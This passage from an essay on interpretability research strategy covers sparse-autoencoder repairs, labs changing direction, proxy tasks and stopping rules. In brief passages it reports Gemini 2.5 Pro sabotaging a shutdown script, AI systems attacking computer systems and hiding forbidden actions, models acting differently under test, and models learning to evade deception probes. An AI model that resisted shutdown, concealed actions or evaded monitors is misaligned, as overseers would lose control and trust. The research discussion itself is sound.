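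| Total for an ordinary SAE | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Error of the smallest dictionary | 1 | 2 |
| Total for a Matryoshka SAE | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Absorption lowers the loss of an ordinary SAE but not of a Matryoshka SAE. The Matryoshka loss can cause other errors, because a latent that has to reconstruct retrievers on its own does so more accurately if it tilts slightly towards w₂.

Smith and colleagues called Matryoshka a fairly small change that seemed to have made substantial progress on absorption. In *SynthSAEBench*, its latents matched the planted features best, but it reconstructed activations poorly, losing some of what the Gated, TopK and JumpReLU designs had gained. Smith and colleagues advised researchers to spend less time on the balance between sparsity and reconstruction. They preferred projects in which researchers find the cause of a known fault, change the design and check whether the fault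 has shrunk.

**Rare latents that drop out.** Huang and colleagues followed this pattern with a fault in TopK. They measured how often a latent active on one text stays active on a paraphrase. For rare latents in GPT-2, the average fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as the limit on active latents rose from 32 to 128, while reconstruction improved. Dictionary size made little difference.

The cause appears to be the cutoff. Allowing more active latents makes those ranked near the cutoff more closely spaced, so a small change in wording can push one out. Active latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent for those farthest from it. In one case, a paraphrase moved a latent from 128th place, the last one allowed, to 155th.

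The researchers added a training term that penalises the SAE when a latent active on the original text fails to score clearly above the latents just below the cutoff on the paraphrase. On texts they had not used to choose the method, the share of rare latents that stayed active rose from 0.467 to 0.555, and reconstruction hardly changed. In earlier validation tests, the term raised this share by 12.3 percentage points, but training the SAE only to activate similar latents on both texts raised it by 7.1 points, so more than half of the improvement did not depend on the diagnosis about the cutoff.

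The repair also transferred poorly. It raised the score from 0.929 to 0.946 on a Qwen model and lowered it from 0.647 to 0.639 on Gemma 2 9B. Huang and colleagues suggest that the repair can help less where fewer latents lie near the cutoff, as in Gemma. Qwen had the most crowded cutoff of the three models but gained little, perhaps because its score was already high. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the results. Correctly predicting the gain on a fourth model from its crowding and starting score would be much better evidence for them.

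The new term works on activations averaged over a whole text, but researchers usually apply SAEs to single tokens. The study also leaves open whether more stable latents help people interpret a model.

These changes make it likely that many faults of SAEs can be fixed one at a time. They are weaker evidence that SAEs are becoming useful. Kantamneni and colleagues found that newer designs reconstructed activations better but did not significantly improve probing. Some of the clearest new successes, such as finding hypotheses about what makes people click on headlines, came from using SAEs in a new way rather than from repairing their design.

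### Saliency maps and circuit discovery

Repairs to saliency maps have mostly improved how the maps look or which formal rules they satisfy. Guided backpropagation removed the noise from plain gradients, but partly by copying the image. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, but this later turned out to be one of the properties that make attributions uninformative about small changes to the input. Grad-CAM responds to the network's weights, but in Nguyen and colleagues' study it helped people judge a classifier no more than an unrelated heatmap did. For the goal of explaining a network's answers, this pattern of repairs is close to what Lakatos meant by a degenerating programme. The maps have still succeeded at locating objects.

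Circuit discovery has a better record. To make a fast search method more accurate, researchers replaced its single gradient with an average over several. On circuits whose correct form they already knew, the method became about as accurate as a slower one that tests each connection by intervening on it.

Circuit research has also produced a prediction of the kind Lakatos valued. OpenAI's researchers used a circuit in a weight-sparse model to predict correctly that long lists would cause mistakes in closing brackets. Ordinary models made the same mistakes. This is a single prediction about a simple task in small models, but a description that merely fitted the existing data could have got it right only by chance.

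### What the record can settle at the time

Researchers can judge a repair without hindsight if they say beforehand what else should improve if it works. Smith and colleagues did this when they predicted that SAE probes would beat linear probes on unfamiliar harmful requests. The linear probes did better, which counts against the programme. Smith and colleagues later doubted that even a perfect SAE would have won. They may be right, but this only explains the failed prediction after the fact until someone uses it to make a new one.

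Peng and colleagues claim that SAEs are better for discovering concepts than for acting on known ones. This claim is at the same stage, because they made it after most of the disappointing results. It will have been a progressive change if SAEs consistently beat strong baselines in future discovery tasks, but it will look like an excuse if its supporters respond to further losses by narrowing what counts as discovery.

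When fixing a method depends on something nobody has invented, we can tell only in hindsight whether it was fixable. In 1969, researchers could not train multilayer networks, and the perceptron's record could not show whether someone would find a way. Similarly, the record of SAEs shows that designers can reduce shrinkage and absorption, but not whether a new objective would find the rare features that current designs miss.

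A record can also mislead when the goal changes. By 2021, probes had a poor record of explaining how a network reaches its answers, but this did not show how well they would later work as monitors for dangerous requests.

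## When to stop: rules and decisions for a research portfolio

Teams have to decide whether to continue with a disappointing method before they know whether it can be fixed. The decision depends on how likely a fix is, how useful a repaired method would be, and what resources the next attempt would need. So a team may reasonably drop a method it could probably fix, or spend another year on one that will probably fail. Several interpretability teams have publicly explained why they changed course.

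### How three laboratories changed course

In March 2025 Smith and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was cutting back its research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Their SAEs had done worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful requests, but they wrote that this result alone would not have been enough for them to cut back. They also considered other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge, and the shortage of positive ones. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, researchers should have had less trouble finding tasks on which SAEs beat simpler methods.

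The team mainly lowered its estimate of how much an improved SAE would be worth, and did not claim that SAEs were beyond repair. It thought the field's large investment made most sense while people hoped that SAEs would transform the rest of interpretability. A tool that is only handy for exploring data justifies less work, even if the chance of improving it stays the same. The team said it might return to SAEs if it found an especially important and tractable research direction, or if others made significant progress on the core faults. Neither condition has a numerical threshold, so it is hard to tell whether later improvements have met them. Other researchers kept working on SAEs. In June 2026, Anthropic published early work on a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE, and described SAEs as a valuable tool.

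In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* went further and announced that the team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team had found progress disappointing, and most existing techniques struggled with the behaviours that now mattered, which involve large models, long written reasoning and tool use. The team also blamed how it had measured progress. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and had found designs with lower reconstruction error, but it could not say what a lower but nonzero error would allow anyone to do.

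Its replacement is the proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal for future ones. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they recognise a test, the proxy task could be to suppress this behaviour in a current model, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team checks a proxy task by asking whether success on it would make the researchers believe they were closer to the real goal. The team would also judge ambitious work by its results on tasks.

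Google DeepMind did not rule out that complete reverse-engineering would succeed with more time, and called it one bet among several. But Wiblin, who interviewed team member Neel Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, had left interpretability earlier. Its researchers helped find the GPT-2 circuit for completing a sentence with the right name. They also developed causal scrubbing, a strict test that swaps activations that should be interchangeable if a hypothesis is true and measures how much of the model's performance remains. Redwood then moved to AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a discussion published in 2023, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt argued that existing work explained too little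 of models' performance to be close to useful, but added that it is hard to be very confident that a new field won't work.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a change in priorities at Anthropic. The team's main aim used to be to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. It now favours work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of abstraction.

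The reasons Lindsey gives first are more about need than about a method's failure. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor models by reading their reasoning may miss more. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

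This difference matters if the announcements are treated as evidence. Greenblatt and the DeepMind team pointed to poor results, which bear on whether the method works. A team that leaves because other work has become urgent gives outsiders little reason to think the method can't be fixed. The three decisions were also not independent. In its essay, the DeepMind team credits Greenblatt and Redwood's Buck Shlegeris with influencing its thinking, and thanks Lindsey for comments on a draft.

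### The case for ambitious work

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied to DeepMind within days. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the goal of fully understanding networks and compares such understanding to using a debugger. A programmer can look for a fault by printing messages from a program, but each message reveals little and may mislead. A debugger shows the program's internal state and often reveals at once that several assumptions were wrong. Understanding a network would similarly help distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same outward behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is scheming. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

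DeepMind's team complained that ambitious work lacked good measures of progress, but Gao disagrees. Researchers can replace activations with ones simulated from their explanations and measure how much the model's performance drops, or test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests. Both explanations of failure predict a zero, so a zero isn't evidence for one over the other. Gao plans to use weaker tests for now and tighten them as methods improve.

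As evidence of progress, Gao compares two circuits. The name-completion circuit from 2022 had over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left the MLP layers unexplained. In OpenAI's weight-sparse models, circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity need only about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the newer work because OpenAI trained those models to have simple circuits, while the older circuit came from an ordinary model. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that researchers can extend the technique to existing models. The next milestone would be a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

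One commenter on Gao's essay doubted that anyone can fully understand an AI system, since it contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could change the answer. Ambitious researchers could settle for answers that are more reliable than those of simpler methods, but then it is unclear how they differ from pragmatic researchers. The commenter still wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue, because they seem especially likely to produce new tools and may carry over better to very different systems.

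Another commenter saw a limit to pragmatic methods. Suppose developers use a probe to detect deception and keep adjusting the model until the probe no longer detects any. They may have removed the deception, or trained the model to represent it in a form the probe can't detect. If they understood what caused the deception, they could correct the cause and would have less need to optimise against the probe.

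Two weeks after DeepMind's essay, Jacob Steinhardt proposed a third position in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025). He finds ambitious work indirect and possibly hopeless, but thinks pragmatic work neglects how networks build complex computations from simpler parts. He proposes training an AI assistant to interpret networks. Researchers would choose a task that requires knowledge of a network's internals, such as predicting the effect of an intervention, and train the assistant on a very large number of examples. They would also force the assistant to pass what it has learned through a form that people can read.

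In Steinhardt's example, the Predictive Concept Decoder, an encoder compresses activations into a short list of concepts. A separate decoder sees only this list and must answer questions about what the model will do. Its predictions are easy to check, and Steinhardt presumes that with enough data and compute, the system would come to understand the model completely. Later evidence gives some reason to doubt this. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a language model to describe activations in words, its descriptions became more informative, but the rate of false claims hardly changed. Their training task was to reconstruct activations, however, so Steinhardt's task of predicting behaviour might work better.

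### Whether researchers can game a proxy task

DeepMind's team pointed out that its plan is vulnerable to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test set full of such admissions and miss every strategic lie. The team advises researchers to look regularly for ways the proxy and the goal could diverge, test on different data, and replace the proxy when it stops tracking the goal.

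*Balancing Rigor and Utility* endorses the pragmatic approach but sees this drift as a risk throughout. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further and argues that a team cannot pursue understanding and a task score at the same time, because work on the score will displace work on understanding. Its example is the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which can invent the thoughts that a monitor is supposed to detect.

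But ambitious research has the same problem. Reconstruction error was a proxy too, and years of work on lowering it brought no significant improvement in probing. Researchers who measure circuits by faithfulness can also tune the ablation method until the score looks good. The risk is a reason to choose proxies carefully rather than work without them. One safeguard is to develop the method on one task and decide whether to continue the project based on a second task that nobody on the team optimises for. If the score rises on the first task but stays flat on the second, the team has probably been fitting the proxy.

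### Rules for a single project

DeepMind's best-known rule applies to projects that start from curiosity and have no task yet. The team sets a time limit in advance and explores freely until then. Internally, it aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working, and drops it if there are no early signs that it is. Every few days, the researchers ask what the main idea is. When the time is up, they look for a task that would validate what they have found, ideally in conversation with someone outside the project. Correctly predicting the effect of an intervention is enough. If they find no such task but want to continue, they may extend the project once, with a new time limit.

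Google DeepMind allows more time for work with slow feedback, such as developing new architectures. A team that drops an approach after two weeks can still try another one on the same problem. Google DeepMind set the two-week rule because it thinks researchers more often persist too long than give up too early.

Some good projects would have struggled under this rule. DeepMind's essay describes one, supervised by Lindsey, that began with the vague question of what a chat model's "Assistant" character is. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. That finding let them ask testable questions, such as whether holding the direction at a high value makes a model harder to jailbreak. DeepMind's team accepts that looser rules suited this group, which had early access to new models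 and good judgement about which leads to follow. A commenter on the essay similarly objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would prove useful. The team had already agreed in the essay that part of the field should ideally work this way, but it expected curiosity-driven research to attract more people than its value justifies.

A second rule is to try simple methods first. The DeepMind researchers saw Gemini 2.5 Pro sabotage a script that was about to shut it down, even after they had told it to allow the shutdown. They began by reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish its maths problems and comply. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, and they stopped investigating. Training an SAE on Gemini first would have taken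 far more work to learn the same thing. Simple methods also provide a baseline for judging complicated ones. The DeepMind researchers would develop a new method only after the standard ones had failed on a task that matters.

These rules fix how long a project lasts but not which result counts as failure. "Signs of life" leaves room for judgement, and researchers may choose the validating task after they have explored. That freedom helps them find ideas, but it also makes it too easy for a method to appear to succeed. If a worthless method has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to work on any one task, a team that tries it on 20 independent tasks has a 64 per cent chance of seeing it appear to work at least once.

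A written failure condition removes most of this freedom. A team using SAEs to detect harmful requests could commit to changing only the training text, dictionary size, encoder and objective, and to training the SAE without labels. It would stop if, after two periods of work, a probe on 20 latents still scored more than 0.01 below a linear probe, averaged over five random seeds, with both tested on newly collected requests. The list of permitted changes prevents the team from quietly switching to a different approach, the new requests prevent it from tuning the method to the test, and averaging over seeds prevents one lucky run from determining the decision.

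The condition should also say what would reopen the project, such as another group's SAE passing the same test. Smith and colleagues point out that even a failed comparison leaves a test that can measure later progress. For example, the SAEBench collection now includes a test that grew out of Farrell and colleagues' work on removing dangerous knowledge.

### How far failures should change a forecast

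A team can put rough numbers on what it has learned. Suppose it begins with even odds that its method is fixable or wrong, and then the method loses to a baseline. A loss is almost certain if the approach is wrong, say 0.95, but an immature version of a good method would usually lose as well, say with probability 0.70. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. Three independent losses multiply the odds by

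1.36 × 1.36 × 1.36 ≈ 2.5

and odds of 2.5 to 1 mean a probability of 2.5/3.5, or 0.71, that the approach is wrong.

Suppose the team instead runs one test designed to separate the explanations, such as training the method on the kind of data it is thought to lack. The probability of seeing no improvement is 0.8 if the approach is wrong and 0.2 if it is fixable. If the method does not improve, the odds that the approach is wrong become 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. This one test is therefore stronger evidence than three losses to a baseline. If one shared defect caused all three losses, they would raise the probability only to about 0.58.

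With the same numbers, a win would be much more informative than a loss. The method beats the baseline with probability 0.05 if the approach is wrong and 0.30 if it is fixable, so a win is six times as likely for a fixable approach. After three independent losses, one win would lower the probability that the approach is wrong from 0.71 to 0.29. This calculation holds only if the team reports every comparison.

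These probabilities are guesses, and two researchers may guess differently. Writing them down before the test shows where they disagree. If one researcher thinks a good but immature method would lose 95 per cent of the time, that researcher's ratio is 1, so no number of losses will change their mind. The two should then look for a different test.

### When another attempt is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the method is fixable, q the chance that one more period of work succeeds if it is, V the value of a working method and c the cost of a period. The team should continue while

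p × q × V > c

Suppose a working method would be worth 120 staff-months to the team, each period costs 12, and q is 0.25. The team starts with p at 0.50. A failed period lowers p, because failure is certain if the approach is wrong and only 75 per cent likely if it is fixable:

new p = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

| Failed periods so far | p | Expected gain from the next period | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
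| 0 | 0.50 | 15.0 | Continue |
| 1 | 0.43 | 12.9 | Continue |
| 2 | 0.36 | 10.8 | Stop |

The team stops after two failed periods, just as it would under DeepMind's rule of one period and one extension. This match depends on the numbers chosen. If a working method were worth 240, the same calculation would allow five failed periods before stopping. A team can therefore rationally persist longer with an ambitious goal than with a modest one, and DeepMind's lower estimate of what SAEs could achieve was a reason to spend less on them.

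Looking one period ahead is enough in this example because each failure makes the next attempt less attractive, while the cost stays the same. This partly answers Feyerabend, who asked why a scientist who may wait should not wait a little longer. At some point, waiting another period is no longer worth the cost. The calculation needs to be redone if q rises or c falls, for instance because someone invents a better training method or AI agents make experiments cheaper. Money already spent does not appear in the formula and should not affect the decision.

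The team can be right to stop even if someone else later repairs the method, as happened with the perceptron. When the team stops, there is still a 36 per cent chance that the method is fixable. Before the work begins, there is a 28 per cent chance that the team will abandon a fixable method.

Whether the team should start also depends on how independent the method's earlier losses to baselines were. Three independent losses would lower the starting value of p from 0.50 to 0.29 and give an expected gain of 8.6, which is too small to justify starting. If the losses shared one cause, p would start at 0.42 and the expected gain would be 12.7, just enough to justify one attempt.

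Before stopping, the team should ask whether a small test could change its mind. Suppose that after two failed periods it can run the separating test described above. An encouraging result would occur 42 per cent of the time and raise p from 0.36 to 0.69. Another period would then have an expected gain of 20.8 staff-months and require 12, for a net gain of 8.8. The test is therefore worth at least 0.42 × 8.8, or about 3.6 staff-months. If it takes less work than that, running it is better than stopping immediately.

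### Dividing a field's effort

A funder can support several methods, and should not simply rank them by expected return. The economist Martin Weitzman studied this kind of problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). Each option is a closed box that costs something to open and contains an unknown reward. The searcher opens boxes one at a time and keeps only the best reward found. Weitzman's rule assigns each box a number z, chosen so that

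cost of opening = average amount by which the reward exceeds z

with rewards below z counting as zero excess. The searcher opens the box with the highest z first and stops when the best reward in hand is larger than every remaining z.

Suppose an ambitious method has a 25 per cent chance of being worth 120, a modest one has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 60, and each costs 12 to try. On its own, the modest method has the higher expected profit, 36 against 18. But the ambitious method has a z of 72, since 0.25 × (120 − 72) = 12, and the modest one has a z of 45. The funder should try the ambitious method first and fall back on the modest one if it fails. This order has an expected profit of 45, compared with 42 for the reverse.

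The rule favours risky options because a failure wastes only the attempt, while a success makes the safer option unnecessary. It assumes there is time to try both. If powerful AI may arrive before a second attempt, the funder can open only one box, and the modest method is better. This is close to the real disagreement between Gao and DeepMind's team. The team particularly values work that would be useful if powerful AI arrives within two to five years. Weitzman's model also assumes that opening a box shows everything in it, whereas the prospects of a research programme become clear slowly. A funder can handle this by deciding separately whether to fund each period of work, as in the stopping rule.

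Philosophers of science have studied what happens when many researchers make such choices at once. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher argued that a community may do better if some of its members work on a method that each of them considers less promising. Suppose ten researchers on method A would have a 60 per cent chance of success, and eight would have 57 per cent because the last two add little. Two researchers on method B have a 15 per cent chance. If the methods fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

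1 − (0.43 × 0.85) ≈ 0.63

which is better than 0.60. Yet everyone who simply wants to back the likeliest winner will choose A. Kitcher noticed that ambition can help. If those who worked on the successful method share the credit equally, each of the two on B can expect slightly more (0.15/2 = 0.075) than each of the eight on A (0.57/8 = 0.071).

Funding several methods reduces risk only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. DeepMind's team found that transcoders and other relatives of the SAE have similar strengths and weaknesses, so a funder who adds a transcoder project to an SAE project gets little protection. Weight-sparse models or Steinhardt's trained assistants would add more protection, because they do not depend on finding the right dictionary for an existing network.

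Kevin Zollman argued in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) that a field that shares all its results can give up on a good idea too early. One of Zollman's examples is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria living in the stomach, most researchers dropped the theory, and it recovered only in the 1980s.

Sharing results can make it more likely that every researcher drops a good method. Suppose an old method works 50 per cent of the time and a new one works 55 per cent of the time, but nobody knows the new one is better. Ten researchers each try the new method ten times, and anyone who sees a success rate of 50 per cent or less gives it up. If they pool their 100 results, there is an 18 per cent chance that all ten drop the new method, and then nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake. If they keep their results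 to themselves, about half will give up the new method, but the chance that all ten do is below 0.1 per cent.

Under secrecy, researchers see few results, so they learn slowly and may stay with a bad method. In Zollman's simulations, some stubbornness can protect diversity even when everyone communicates, but combining it with little communication can prevent agreement for a very long time. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor later found, in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), that limited communication helps mainly when the problem is hard and the community or its experiments are small. A funder can get much of the benefit without secrecy by guaranteeing a few groups support for a fixed period, regardless of their first results.

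Single neurons may prove to be an idea that the field dropped too early. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this was mostly a fixable failure, caused by weak tools and a flawed network design. Cammarata helped find the original evidence for superposition and now works at the company Goodfire. In the last layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent were. In Qwen3-32B, a language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron responses have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI rated about 1.7 per cent of a language model's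 neurons as interpretable.

Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on the threshold chosen for weak responses and on what counts as one job. The claim also fits poorly with Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that newer image models were no easier for people to interpret, although they did not test the improved InceptionV1. Rating the neurons of an untrained network with the same tools would be a useful null control. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises related evidence from Goodfire that does not depend on such ratings. In one type of language model, removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. This shows that few neurons matter at a time, but not that people can understand them. Even so, the results are strong enough to justify a few groups working on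 neurons while most of the field works on something else.

It isn't clear which approach now has fewer researchers. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that pragmatic interpretability had 30 to 60 full-time staff and reverse engineering had 100 to 200, though these figures are rough and count some researchers twice. By these figures, pragmatic work was the smaller side when DeepMind called for more of it in 2025. Anthropic's team has since moved the same way, so the next funder should count again before assuming that ambitious work has too many people.

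### Written criteria at AstraZeneca

Drug companies have long experience of ending projects, and AstraZeneca has published what happened when it made its criteria explicit. Cook and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline*, reviewed the company's projects from 2005 to 2010. They drew up five questions to ask about each project, covering the biological target, the tissue, safety, the choice of patients and the commercial prospects. Some of the criteria separated good projects from bad ones fairly well. Among projects in phase 2 clinical trials, 73 per cent of those with genetic evidence linking the target to the disease were still active or had succeeded, compared with 43 per cent of those without.

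The question about tissue resembles asking whether a failure is fixable or the approach is wrong. If a drug reaches the right tissue and acts on its target but still does not help patients, the theory about the target is probably wrong. If too little of the drug reached the tissue, the trial never tested the theory, and a better molecule might work. A company can tell these cases apart afterwards if it measures exposure in the tissue during the trial. Similarly, before comparing an SAE with a baseline, an interpretability team can check that the SAE's latents are alive and that its training text covers the task.

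*Impact of a five-dimensional framework on R&D productivity at AstraZeneca* (Morgan et al., 2018) reports that between 2005 and 2010, 4 per cent of the company's candidate drugs made it from nomination to the end of phase III, the last phase of trials before approval. Between 2012 and 2016, 19 per cent did. The company attributes part of the increase to a culture that rewarded people for finding out the truth about a project instead of for moving it forward.

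This comparison has no control group, and the company changed much else in the same years, including which diseases it worked on and how it chose its drugs. A success rate can also rise because a company starts fewer projects. If 4 per cent of 100 candidates succeed, the company has four drugs, and 19 per cent of 20 candidates gives about the same number at a lower cost. If the stricter criteria had also removed a few risky projects with very large potential, the success rate would not show the loss. An interpretability laboratory that adopts written criteria should therefore record the projects it stops and occasionally check whether anyone else has made them work.
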